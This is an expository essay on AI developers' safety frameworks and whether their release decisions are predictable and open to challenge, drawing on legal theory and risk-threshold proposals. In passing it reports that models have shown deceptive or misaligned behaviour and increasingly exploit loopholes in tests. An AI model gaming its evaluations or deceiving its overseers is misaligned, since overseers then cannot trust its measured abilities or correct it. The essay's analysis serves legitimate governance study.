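# Whether written safety frameworks make AI developers' decisions predictable and open to challenge

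## What safety frameworks are, and what "predictable" and "contestable" mean

A safety framework is a document in which a company that develops AI models describes how it assesses severe risks from those models and how it decides whether to train, use or release them. These risks include help with biological weapons, automated attacks on critical computer systems, and AI that speeds up AI research beyond what people can supervise. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures people in the thousands, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Companies began writing these documents voluntarily, but *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how the documents change over time, notes that California now requires large developers to publish one and that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires its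 signatories to maintain one.

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy ties stronger protections to described levels of model ability, and since February 2026 it has also provided for Risk Reports, which periodically assess the risks of Anthropic's models. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions up to May 2026 on its page of updates. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The second version, from April 2025, tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. It was still in force when OpenAI announced a rewrite in August 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework centres on "Critical Capability Levels", the levels at which a model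 could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company did nothing to reduce it.

Twelve companies publish such a document. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists the other nine as Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Zhu still counted twelve in September 2026. Twenty companies had promised a framework under commitments first made at a summit in Seoul in 2024, but eight had not delivered one, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). Six of the eight, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had published no such document. IBM and Samsung had published limited disclosures, but *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) does not count these because they do not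 address the risks of the most advanced models.

A safety framework governs the people who run an AI company. It differs from a model specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how a model should behave, including what it should refuse, whose instructions it should follow, and how candid it should be. A company that releases a chatbot without running the tests it promised to run has violated its safety framework, regardless of how the chatbot behaves.

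A developer can move a risk from one sort of document to the other. OpenAI used to include persuasion, the risk that a model could manipulate people on a large scale, as a category in the Preparedness Framework. In 2025 it removed the category on the ground that the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm, and said it would handle persuasion through the Model Spec, its usage policies and investigations of misuse. OpenAI's models still have instructions about political manipulation, but no level of persuasive skill now triggers a release decision under the Preparedness Framework.

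### One release decision, step by step

Suppose a company has trained a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software, and must decide whether to sell access to it. Most frameworks handle this decision with what the writer Holden Karnofsky has called an if-then commitment, which Zhang and colleagues summarise as a promise that if a model has a certain capability, certain protections must be in place. Getting from the "if" to the "then" takes several steps, and at each one the drafters can settle some things in advance and have to leave others for later.

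The company needs a list of threats before it can test for them. OpenAI tracks a capability if it could plausibly lead to severe harm, if the company can measure it, if existing tools could not already cause the harm, and if the harm would be immediate or irreversible. These criteria are fairly definite, but OpenAI applies them through what it calls a holistic risk assessment, and other companies have different lists. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the wording of three companies' frameworks and finds that Anthropic dropped cyberattacks as a category in version 3.0 of its policy, while OpenAI had two cyber thresholds and Google DeepMind had one. Anthropic still tests for cyber ability, but under that version no cyber test result commits it to new protections. A reader therefore can't predict what will happen to the flaw-finding model without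 knowing which company developed it.

For each threat on the list, the drafters then describe a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the company must strengthen safeguards or make a further decision. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level for cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets. It reaches "Critical" if, equipped with tools, it can find unknown flaws and build working exploits for them across many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on such targets given only a high-level goal. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on whether the model gives attackers enough help to add expected harm on a severe scale. Because OpenAI's test concerns what the model can do and Google DeepMind's concerns the effects in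 the world, the same model could reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold, as Anterola and colleagues point out. The descriptions are public and fixed until someone amends them, but readers have to guess how hardened "reasonably hardened" is and how much help is enough.

Evaluations are tests of how capable a model is, and a framework can specify much about them in advance. OpenAI requires every covered model to take a set of automated tests before release. For each test, it sets beforehand an "indicative threshold", a score suggesting that the model may have reached the capability in question. It also tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, so that refusals don't hide the model's ability. A timetable is even easier to specify, and checking whether a company kept to it takes no judgement. Anthropic's first policy called for evaluations every three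 months, and in October 2024 the company reported that it had finished its latest round three days late. In the same review, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it try a problem several times and keeping the best answer. It is much harder to specify how much of this effort is enough, and OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. Companies also often use their own private tests, which makes it difficult for anyone else to verify that a model has crossed a threshold, as Anterola and colleagues observe.

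The next step is the determination, the company's formal finding that a model has or has not reached a threshold, and it depends on judgment as well as test scores. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal committee reads the test results and then makes what OpenAI calls a "holistic judgment" on all the available evidence, including how sound the tests were. If the scores stay under the indicative thresholds, the committee may conclude that the model lacks the capability, or it may ask for deeper research, such as laboratory studies or attempts by human experts to get dangerous help out of the model. Anthropic has also acknowledged relying on judgment when a model is close to a threshold. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds for automated AI research, but added that ruling the threshold out required assessments "more subjective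 than we would like".

Determining whether a model has reached a threshold can also take time, and the company has to decide what to do in the meantime. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. This was a preliminary assessment, not a classification, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), but OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements. On September 1, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that it had gathered more evidence and now believed the model met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. Drafters therefore have to choose which duties apply when a company cannot rule out that a model has reached a threshold, and which apply when it believes the model has. Anthropic acted on the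 weaker finding in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold.

If the committee finds that the flaw-finding model is at the High level, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it releases the model. In an appendix, OpenAI gives examples of such safeguards, including training the model to refuse, monitoring how people use it and restricting who gets access, but cautions that they are not a definitive checklist. The rule for the Critical level in the framework's table is more direct. OpenAI halts further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, though OpenAI itself writes the specification that would lift the halt.

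In judging whether safeguards suffice, OpenAI's committee also considers marginal risk, meaning the risk that a release would add to what other developers' models already pose. If a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, provided that it judges that the overall risk won't rise meaningfully, says publicly that it is making the change, and stays more protective than the rival. Working out the required safeguards therefore takes knowledge of what competitors have done as well as knowledge of OpenAI's model. There was also no consensus on what level of risk is acceptable, according to the March 2025 edition of METR's survey.

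Approval is mostly a matter of procedure, which a framework's drafters can set in advance. At OpenAI, a committee makes recommendations, the company's leadership makes the final decision, and a committee of the board oversees it. But the drafters can't settle in advance what the leadership will decide, because it may approve or reject the recommendations. Release is also only the last step that needs approval. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a path from research to use by the company's own staff to release, with a safety review before each move.

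The company then publishes an account. For major releases, OpenAI commits to publishing the scope of its testing, its evaluation of each tracked category and its reasons for going ahead. It reserves the right to redact or summarise this information, for instance to protect intellectual property.

Not every framework has all of these parts. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve documents, conditions for halting a release in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. All twelve had some provision for accountability and for updating the policy. OpenAI's framework is among the more detailed, so a reader may not be able to trace a decision through another, such as Cohere's, in the same way.

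### Why anyone wants an office to be calculable

The hope behind writing safety frameworks down is old. The sociologist Max Weber gave the classic account of it in *Economy and Society*, published after he died in 1920. He described modern bureaucracy, in private firms as well as in states, as rule-bound, impersonal and calculable. It is rule-bound because officials have fixed areas of authority, keep written files, and work under general rules that are more or less stable and can be learned. It is impersonal because officials decide "without regard for persons", meaning that neither the applicant's rank or charm nor the official's likes and dislikes should affect the decision. It is calculable because someone who knows the rules and the facts of a case can work out beforehand what the office will do. Weber thought calculable rules were the most important element for a modern bureaucracy.

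Predictability, impersonality and rule-following usually occur together, but they don't have to. A king who always favours his cousins is predictable but not impersonal. An office can follow its rules exactly and still be unpredictable to everyone who deals with it, if it has too many rules or they contradict each other.

Weber had two groups in mind who benefit. Businesses want official work done precisely, quickly and without ambiguity, because they have to plan around it. Citizens in a mass democracy want equality before the law and guarantees against arbitrary treatment, which they lacked when decisions depended on a lord's personal favour. Both interests carry over to the release of AI models, and the people who hold them don't take part in the decision. A software company that builds on a model wants to know under what conditions the developer would withhold the next one. People whom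 a cyberattack could harm want some assurance that the developer won't release a dangerous model because a competitor has just launched an impressive one.

Weber also held that every act of a bureaucracy rests, in principle, on reasons that people can rationally debate. The official either applies a norm to the case or weighs ends against means, and owes reasons either way. But Weber saw that bureaucracies hide their knowledge and intentions from criticism where they can, and he called the official secret a specific invention of bureaucracy. Weber's businessman may therefore be able to plan around an office that nobody outside can question, which is a good reason to assess predictability and contestability separately when judging a safety framework.

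### Rules, standards and discretion

Lawyers distinguish between rules and standards. Lawmakers fix the content of a rule in advance, while the content of a standard becomes definite only when someone applies it. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a rule, because applying it requires knowing only the car's speed. "Drive safely" is a standard, because whoever applies it has to consider the rain, the traffic and the state of the tyres.

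People applying a text have discretion when they can choose between outcomes without breaking it. Suppose the law lets a police officer who stops a driver for going 53 either issue a fine or give a warning. Either choice is lawful, even though the speed limit itself is exact. Standards usually leave discretion, but the amount varies. Two sensible judges could disagree about whether driving at 60 was safe on a dry, empty road at noon, but a judge who ruled that driving at 120 past a school in fog was safe would have misapplied the standard.

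Safety frameworks contain rules, standards and discretion. Anthropic's three-month interval was a rule, "sufficiently minimize" is a standard, and the power of OpenAI's leadership to approve or reject a recommendation is discretion. Mixed provisions are troublesome because a quick reader will take them for rules. For example, "If a model reaches the Critical level, halt development until safeguards are specified" depends on a holistic judgement of whether a model has reached that level, so the whole provision is no more exact than that judgement. Similarly, if a law fined anyone who drives unsafely exactly 200 euros, drivers would know the amount but couldn't be sure when they owed it.

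Rules and standards give outsiders different things to rely on, but this doesn't show that standards are worse. An exact rule can still be foolish, such as a speed limit that allows someone to drive at 49 on sheet ice.

### Two tests

A decision is predictable if informed readers of the framework, given the same facts as the company, would foresee it. One could test this by giving several people who know the field the framework, the test results and a description of the safeguards, then asking each separately what the company will do. The decision was predictable if they all anticipate it correctly, whereas disagreement among them means the framework left it open.

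The condition about the same facts excludes surprises caused by secrecy, such as a release that surprises someone because the company kept its test results private. Secrecy is a separate problem from vague wording. The forecast must also come from reading the framework. A cynic who always bets that the company will release its model may be right most of the time without reading it. The company's conduct is then predictable in an everyday sense, but not because of the document. The test is whether reading the text improves the forecast, and the informative cases are those in which the text supports one decision and the company's commercial interest favors another.

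A decision is contestable only if someone outside the group that made it can learn that it happened, see the reasons and evidence, challenge it before a forum, and get it changed. All four conditions must hold. Outsiders include employees who had no part in the decision, as well as researchers, customers and governments. A forum is any body that has to consider the challenge, such as a court, a regulator, a board committee or a reviewer with real powers. An angry post on social media doesn't meet this standard because nobody has to answer it, although it can embarrass a company into changing course. OpenAI met the first condition and part of the second when it published its finding on Astra with some account of its reasons. An outsider who thought the finding was wrong would still have needed the underlying evidence and a forum in which to challenge it.

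A decision can be predictable without being contestable, or the reverse. Suppose one company commits in its framework to release no model that scores above 60 percent on a certain test of hacking skill. It applies this rule faithfully but keeps the scores secret and hears no appeals. Its decisions are predictable because anyone who had the score would know the decision. But if a technician botches the test and a dangerous model scores 40, no outsider will be able to discover or correct the mistake. A second company commits only to release a model when the risk is acceptable, but it must publish all its evidence, and an independent panel hears objections and can reverse the release. Informed readers would disagree about what this company will do next, but any of them could challenge the result and perhaps win. A more precise definition of "acceptable" would help people who need to plan around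 the second company. More precision would not help critics of the first, who already have an exact threshold but need the score and someone to hear their appeal.

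## The case for fixed rules

A company can make a release decision predictable by making most of it before the model exists. It writes down which test result would count as dangerous and what it will do if it gets that result. Once the model has been tested, the company only has to check the result against what it wrote. Holden Karnofsky made the best-known case for this approach in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). He is defending an idea he helped design. He worked on it with METR in 2023 and now works at Anthropic on the design of its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to the Berkman Klein Center's profile *Holden Karnofsky*.

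Karnofsky's if-then commitments tie required safeguards to a model's capabilities. The developer promises to delay release, or even training, if the safeguards aren't ready. In his main example, the "if" is that a model can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. He suggests imagining someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise, and taking "substantial" to mean more than 10 percent. The "then" is that the developer may release the model only in a form that would reliably keep even a determined user from getting such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A developer that can't do both shouldn't release the model or even keep it.

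Nobody can test for this capability directly, since that would mean asking novices to build and release a weapon. Developers use substitutes, such as laboratory tasks with a harmless microbe or, most often, sets of questions strictly easier than the real task. A model that fails these questions probably can't do the real task, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous. Karnofsky therefore wants the safeguards to be required when tests show that a model is getting close to the capability. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), a proposed scheme for grading these documents from A to F, includes safety margins of this kind among the signs of a robust framework.

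### Why commit in advance

People can agree on a condition for stronger safeguards even if they disagree about the risk. Someone who expects dangerous models next year and someone who expects none for fifty years can both sign Karnofsky's commitment, because the first expects it to bring in strong safeguards soon and the second expects to pay for little more than some testing. METR made the same argument in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), provided the tests are accurate enough. This is a demanding requirement. Tests that miss danger would deny the first person the safeguards they expected, and tests that constantly raise false alarms would impose safeguards on the second without good reason. METR conceded that nobody could be sure of building tests that avoid both faults.

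A written condition also gives people inside the company a deadline. If the company expects a model with the dangerous capability in two years, it can work out how many security engineers it needs to hire by then. Karnofsky cites Anthropic's report that its security and safety teams had to hire much faster to have a reasonable chance of meeting the standard for its next class of models. He also hopes for a "race to the top", in which companies have a commercial reason to get good at building safeguards because they can sell powerful models only with strong ones.

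For predictability, the most important argument for fixed rules is that they counter the temptation to excuse a bad test result. Suppose a company has spent a year and a billion dollars on a model, its customers are waiting, and one test comes back worse than expected. The people reading the result then have a strong incentive to conclude that the risk is acceptable. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call this motivated reasoning and argue that a company can guard against it by deciding how much risk is acceptable before it knows the result. At that stage, the company doesn't know which product the limit will delay.

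A forum post, *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, applies this argument to the recent past. It describes commitments that people might have written in 2020, such as pausing development if an AI system showed deceptive or misaligned behaviour. Models have since done such things or come close, so the post argues that companies should pause now, as they would have promised to. The example illustrates well how standards can slide when nobody writes them down. It's weaker as an argument for pausing, because the author chose the commitments after seeing what happened, and people in 2020 might have written different ones.

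Precommitment also works only if breaking the commitment has real consequences. A company that can amend its framework the week before a release risks little more than embarrassment. Karnofsky accepts this. He doesn't expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities, and he thinks the system will eventually need regulation and outside auditors. Anthropic's later retreat from promises to hold back unilaterally suggests he was right to worry.

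Fixed rules are useful to outsiders too. Under the European Union's code of practice, developers estimate when they might build a model that exceeds their highest current risk tier, and Zhang and colleagues point out that this lets authorities prepare. Shared thresholds could also help rival developers coordinate. *Coordinated Pausing* examines how they could all pause if one of them discovered a sufficiently dangerous capability, which would be much easier if they had already agreed which capabilities would trigger a pause. This planning works only if people interpret the thresholds the same way. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore calls for thresholds specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would reach the same conclusion.

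One worry is that careful companies will stop while careless ones carry on. METR addressed this by writing an exception into the rule. A developer may continue if it believes that the risk from other developers is unacceptably high and it has exhausted other ways of preventing it, including pressing hard for regulation. But it must then tell its employees, its board and the government that it is using the exception and that its own work is no longer safe. "Unacceptably high" is a standard rather than a fixed rule, so the exception gives back some of the discretion that the rule removed. The duty to disclose is much more definite and would make the exception unpleasant to use.

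Defenders of fixed rules can accept that the first draft may be wrong. Karnofsky calls the existing commitments experiments and prototypes, and in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024) he favours releasing risk policies early and improving them with experience. He also thinks that if-then commitments suit sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents. Frequent revision is in some tension with precommitment, since a rule doesn't bind a company that can change it whenever it becomes inconvenient. Companies can combine the two only if they make changes openly and well before the decisions those changes affect. METR asked for something similar when it said that companies shouldn't change their policies in a rushed or opaque way.

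### From a risk tolerance to a halt

In Karnofsky's example, someone still has to judge how much protection is enough. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, try to replace that judgement with measurement. Their proposal is the most rule-like available, and it starts with the amount of harm that society will accept.

Campos and colleagues say a risk tolerance should ideally combine a probability and a severity over a period of time. Where severity is hard to measure, the tolerance can be the probability of a described event, such as a 10 percent chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the tolerance through a democratic process. Until then, they want developers to consult the public and then set and document their own.

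A company can't directly measure the yearly probability of a disaster, so it needs indicators that it can measure. A key risk indicator is a measurable sign of danger. It is usually a model's score on a test of some ability, but it can also come from outside the company, such as growing criminal use of language models. A key control indicator is a measurable sign of how well the safeguards work. It might be the percentage of successful attempts to bypass the model's restrictions, or a rating of how hard it would be to steal the model's weights. The company sets thresholds for the two kinds of indicator in pairs. When a risk indicator reaches its threshold, the paired control indicator must reach its own. If the company can't achieve that, it must pause development until it can.

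The paper gives one fictional example. If a model scores 60 percent on Cybench, a benchmark of hacking tasks, the company must maintain "security level 3", a grade of protection against theft of the weights. This is supposed to keep the chance of economic damage above $500 million under 1 percent per year. (The paper has "below $500M", which must be a slip.)

Campos and colleagues don't show how they would get from a tolerance of 1 percent a year to a particular safeguard, but it can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose 20 criminal groups would each attempt one attack of this size per year if they had unrestricted use of the model, and that a model scoring 60 percent gives each attempt a 0.5 percent chance of success, up from practically zero without it. If all 20 groups get the model, the chance of at least one success in a year is about 20 × 0.005, or 10 percent. That is ten times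 the tolerance, so the safeguards have to keep out nine in ten groups.

More generally, let N be the number of groups, s the share of them that get past the safeguards, and p the chance that an attempt succeeds. When the risk is small, the yearly probability of a disaster is roughly N × s × p. To stay within a tolerance T, the company needs

s ≤ T / (N × p).

With the numbers above, s can be at most 0.01 / (20 × 0.005), or 10 percent. Suppose the next model scores 80 percent on Cybench and raises p to 2 percent. The limit on s then drops to 2.5 percent, or one group in forty. If the company's safeguards still let in one group in ten, the yearly risk is about 4 percent and the company has to stop.

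Any two of a company's risk tolerance, model capability and safeguards determine the third. Campos and colleagues expect that developers will have few safeguards against the worst risks and will therefore have to limit capability. In the invented example, a company that can keep out only nine groups in ten can't go beyond the model that scores 60 percent.

A company can also divide its risk tolerance among different threats. One that wants a very good coding model might allot most of its tolerance to cyberattacks and leave less for everything else. If it allotted only half of its 1 percent to the attacks in the example, it would have to keep out nineteen of the twenty groups.

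The paper's example is incomplete because security level 3 protects the weights from thieves but does nothing about a paying customer who uses the model to plan an attack. To address that misuse, the company would need a second pair of thresholds, with a control indicator such as the success rate of attempts to get around the model's restrictions. For very capable models, Campos and colleagues also want positive proof that the model itself won't cause harm, but they acknowledge that in early 2025 no method could provide it with high confidence. Read strictly, their rule would halt development at that level of capability.

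### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

Other dangerous industries already have explicit risk limits. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely should occur no more than once per billion flight hours, which Campos and colleagues calculate is once in 114,155 years of flying. For each nuclear plant, British regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million, according to Koessler and colleagues.

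Industries that set two limits like this commonly require operators to make any risk between them "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. So even an industry known for its calculations uses fixed rules at the two limits and a standard between them.

Exact risk limits vary widely across industries and countries. Koessler and colleagues report that the acceptable yearly likelihood of an accident killing 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Each figure is a choice that may be wrong, but stating it precisely lets the public see what was chosen.

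AI safety frameworks typically contain no such figures, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the *International AI Safety Report*. A few do contain numbers. Magic and xAI set thresholds as benchmark scores, but these measure what a model can do, not how many people it's likely to hurt. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) says that frontier AI risk management generally departs from practice in safety-critical industries by using capability as a stand-in for risk. Capability is an imperfect stand-in because harm also depends on conditions outside the model. The same hacking skill is more dangerous when hospitals run outdated software.

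Ziosi and colleagues also warn about relying on marginal risk. Developers measure it against different baselines, including their own previous model and their competitors' models, and these baselines change over time. If each of ten releases is 10 percent riskier than the one before, each increase looks modest, but the tenth release is about 2.6 times as risky as the model before the first. With a fixed tolerance, the company would notice the cumulative increase because it would compare each release with the same number.

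### Gamed targets and doubtful probabilities

If a single number decides whether a company may sell its product, the company has an incentive to produce a favorable number. Koessler and colleagues raise this problem with their own proposal. Fixing the acceptable risk in advance removes one opportunity for motivated reasoning, but it increases the temptation to underestimate the actual risk, which is easy to do because the estimate is so uncertain. Test scores can also mislead, because a company might put little effort into drawing out a model's abilities, and Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to exploit loopholes in tests.

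The usual reply is to give the measuring to people with no stake in the result. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or require companies to use outside assessors and divide the question among them. For example, one assessor could estimate how much a model helps someone acquire a pathogen, and another how much it helps with releasing it. An assessor who sees only one step can't easily tell which answer would get the model approved. Campos and colleagues want independent parties to vet the tests and run their own, and developers to try as hard to bring out dangerous abilities as a real attacker would.

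I would not expect these measures to end gaming, but gaming isn't a special weakness of rules.

A company that relies on overall judgement can slant its conclusions as easily as one that follows fixed rules, and it leaves less evidence of having done so. When a company publishes its threshold and testing method, a critic can at least repeat the test and identify the step where the company went wrong. Critics lose this advantage if the company keeps its method and scores secret.

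The more serious objection is that a probability of AI disaster may only appear to be calculated. Aviation engineers can calculate a figure like one in a billion from the failure records of pumps, valves and sensors. There have been few AI disasters to learn from, and Koessler and colleagues admit that estimates have to rest mostly on models and expert opinion.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack, breaking each into the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage done. For one kind of attack, nine security experts estimated how these factors would change as AI models scored better on benchmarks. They gave two rounds of estimates with a discussion in between. Their answers varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for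 probabilities, and they spread further apart as the benchmark tasks got harder. The estimates were therefore least reliable for the most capable models, where a halt rule would matter most. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet.

Publishing numerical risk estimates helps experts find out exactly where they disagree. If two people call a risk "moderate", they may not notice that one is imagining five attackers and the other five hundred. Koessler and colleagues add that a company accepts some level of risk whenever it releases a model, even if it refuses to estimate that risk. Without a figure, nobody outside the company can tell what level it accepted.

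In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argues that officials turn to strict calculation when outsiders distrust them, which helps explain why even a doubtful number can be attractive. The US Army Corps of Engineers developed increasingly formal cost-benefit rules while railways, power companies and rival agencies attacked its projects. French state engineers, whose position was more secure, could rely more on their own judgement. AI companies resemble the Corps, since they profit from the releases they approve and outsiders have little reason to trust their judgement. But Porter's history also supports the objection that a calculation can protect an official from the charge of favouritism even when its inputs are poor, while the safety of people living below a dam depends on those inputs being right.

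Koessler and colleagues want companies to state how much risk is acceptable, use that figure to help choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds to make decisions, because companies can test abilities more reliably than they can estimate the probability of disasters. Outsiders could then argue about the doubtful probabilities in advance, while the company applied a firmer rule when it made the decision. For now, though, Koessler and colleagues want even capability thresholds to inform decisions rather than determine them. A company could keep a capability threshold that its own estimates showed to be too lax if it thought the benefits were large or had good reason to distrust the estimates.

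## The case for judgement guided by published aims

Koessler and colleagues still recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds. Others think even that is premature while the science of testing is young. They think a company should publish its aims and reasoning, and decide about each model once the model exists. A company that decides earlier is writing rules for models that don't exist yet. When Anthropic wrote its first policy in September 2023, language models were essentially chat interfaces. By February 2026, as Anthropic pointed out, they could browse the web, run code and use computers.

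### What drafters can't foresee

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made the general argument in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). His example is a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly excludes cars, but it's unclear whether it excludes bicycles or roller skates, which resemble cars in some ways but not others. Hart calls this the open texture of rules. Guidance on interpretation can reduce the uncertainty but can't remove it, because the guidance is also written in general words. Someone eventually has to decide whether a new case is similar enough to the clear ones.

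Hart thinks careful drafting can't solve this, because drafters don't know all the facts that will come up and haven't fully decided what they want. The people who banned vehicles had decided that quiet mattered more than letting cars in, but they hadn't thought of electric toy cars, so they hadn't decided whether quiet mattered more than a child's fun with one. Defining a vehicle as anything with wheels and a motor would have given a certain answer, but only by settling the question "in advance, but also in the dark".

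A safety framework can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a company promised in 2023 never to release a model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software, because it was worried about criminals. When the company builds such a model, the people who maintain the software want it too, so that they can repair the flaws first. The rule still forbids the release, although nobody weighed how much the model would help criminals against how much it would help maintainers.

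Lon Fuller went further than Hart in their 1958 debate. As *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) recounts, he insisted that the words of a rule can never determine an outcome by themselves. His counterexample was a working military truck that local people want to mount in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but keeping it out seems to miss the point of the rule.

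Hart's own position was more moderate. He thought fixed rules suit conduct in which one feature nearly always outweighs the rest. For example, the law forbids killing, with a few exceptions, instead of asking for "due respect for human life". Where circumstances vary too much, lawmakers set a standard such as reasonable care and let courts apply it, or ask a specialist body to work out what counts as a "safe system" in each industry. Some AI releases look like Hart's example of killing, since it's hard to think of circumstances that would justify selling the public a model that reliably guides novices in making a pandemic weapon. A company can rule out such a sale in advance without prejudging much, but it can't easily say in advance which test results would show that it has such a model.

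### When a rule is worth its cost

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) bases the choice between the two on how much work each takes. Rules typically take more work to create, because lawmakers have to decide the right answer beforehand. Standards take more work to use, because people have to figure out what the standard requires of them, and a court has to do so again when it judges what they did. Rules therefore save work overall when the same sort of case comes up often.

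In symbols, let F be the extra cost of writing a rule and a the extra cost of applying a standard to one case. Over n cases, the rule is cheaper if

n × a > F.

Two examples with invented figures show how much n matters. Suppose a study to set a speed limit costs €1 million, and arguing about whether a driver's speed was safe costs €100 more per case than reading a speed camera. The limit pays for itself after 10,000 cases, which a city might have in a year. Now suppose a company needs €20 million of laboratory studies to set a sound threshold for dangerous biological ability, and judging each model without it costs an extra €2 million. The threshold pays for itself only after ten models. If the company releases three major models a year and the threshold is obsolete after two years, it covers only six models, and the company has spent €20 million to save €12 million.

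This calculation favours judgement for frontier releases, which are few and unlike one another. Because the stakes are high, each decision justifies substantial resources, and a crude rule's mistakes could do serious harm. Biased judgement could do just as much harm, though, and the calculation doesn't account for bias.

Kaplow also gives a reason to prefer rules. People are more likely to act as the law intends if they can easily find out beforehand what it requires. A company that needs two years to protect a model's weights has to know the security target long before release, so a standard defined only on the day of the decision comes too late. The round of tests, its date and the published report also recur with every model. Kaplow's analysis thus supports rules for security targets and routine procedure, and judgement for the decision itself.

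A decision made late can still be precise. Kaplow separates when a law gets its content from how detailed that content is, and a company's reasons for releasing one model can be more detailed than its whole framework. But an adjudicator applies the standards Kaplow discusses, whereas a company that applies its own framework writes the standard, acts on it and then judges whether it complied.

### Principles and close oversight

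Regulators face the same choice when they write requirements for AI companies. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) compare rule-based regulation, which requires or prohibits specific behaviour, with principle-based regulation, which sets a broad aim and leaves companies to work out how to meet it. Rules give companies more certainty and make compliance easier to check, but they go out of date, and companies can exploit their loopholes, as Volkswagen did with diesel emissions. Principles last longer and encourage companies to invent better safeguards. They also cost more to enforce, and regulators may apply them arbitrarily.

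Schuett and colleagues recommend specific rules only where people understand the risk and know how to reduce it. Microbiology laboratories in the United States work under such rules. Their biosafety levels, the model for Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, specify details such as where to put handwashing sinks. AI developers had no comparable knowledge in 2024. The risks were changing quickly, work on capability thresholds had barely begun, nobody had established best practice for testing dangerous abilities, and experts disagreed widely about which safeguards suited which abilities. Schuett and colleagues concluded that a legal duty to have a safety framework should stay abstract for now, though regulators could already specify what information developers must report.

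They expect regulation of AI to become more rule-based as best practices emerge. The American nuclear regulator, by contrast, began with specific requirements and loosened them from the 1990s, after they had failed to prevent the accident at Three Mile Island and had come to seem too burdensome. Detailed rules can evidently be premature even when a regulator has plenty of expertise.

Schuett and colleagues assume that developers' incentives diverge from the public interest. They are unsure whether this favours principles or rules, since a company may interpret a principle to suit itself or game a rule. They therefore pair broad principles with close oversight. Regulators would have access to inside information and the power to correct a company's practices, and some officials might work permanently in developers' offices. A company that adopts broad principles without such oversight follows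 only part of their proposal.

### Why Anthropic gave up its fixed levels

Anthropic's AI Safety Levels were sets of safeguards that became compulsory when a model reached a stated ability. In February 2026 the company kept the third level, which was already in place, and dropped its plan for fixed levels above it. It now recommends that developers whose models reach certain thresholds make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, stress that this recommendation is for the whole industry and that Anthropic doesn't commit to following it alone. The company's own commitments include publishing Risk Reports every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals on which it publicly grades its own progress.

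Anthropic's first reason was that its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

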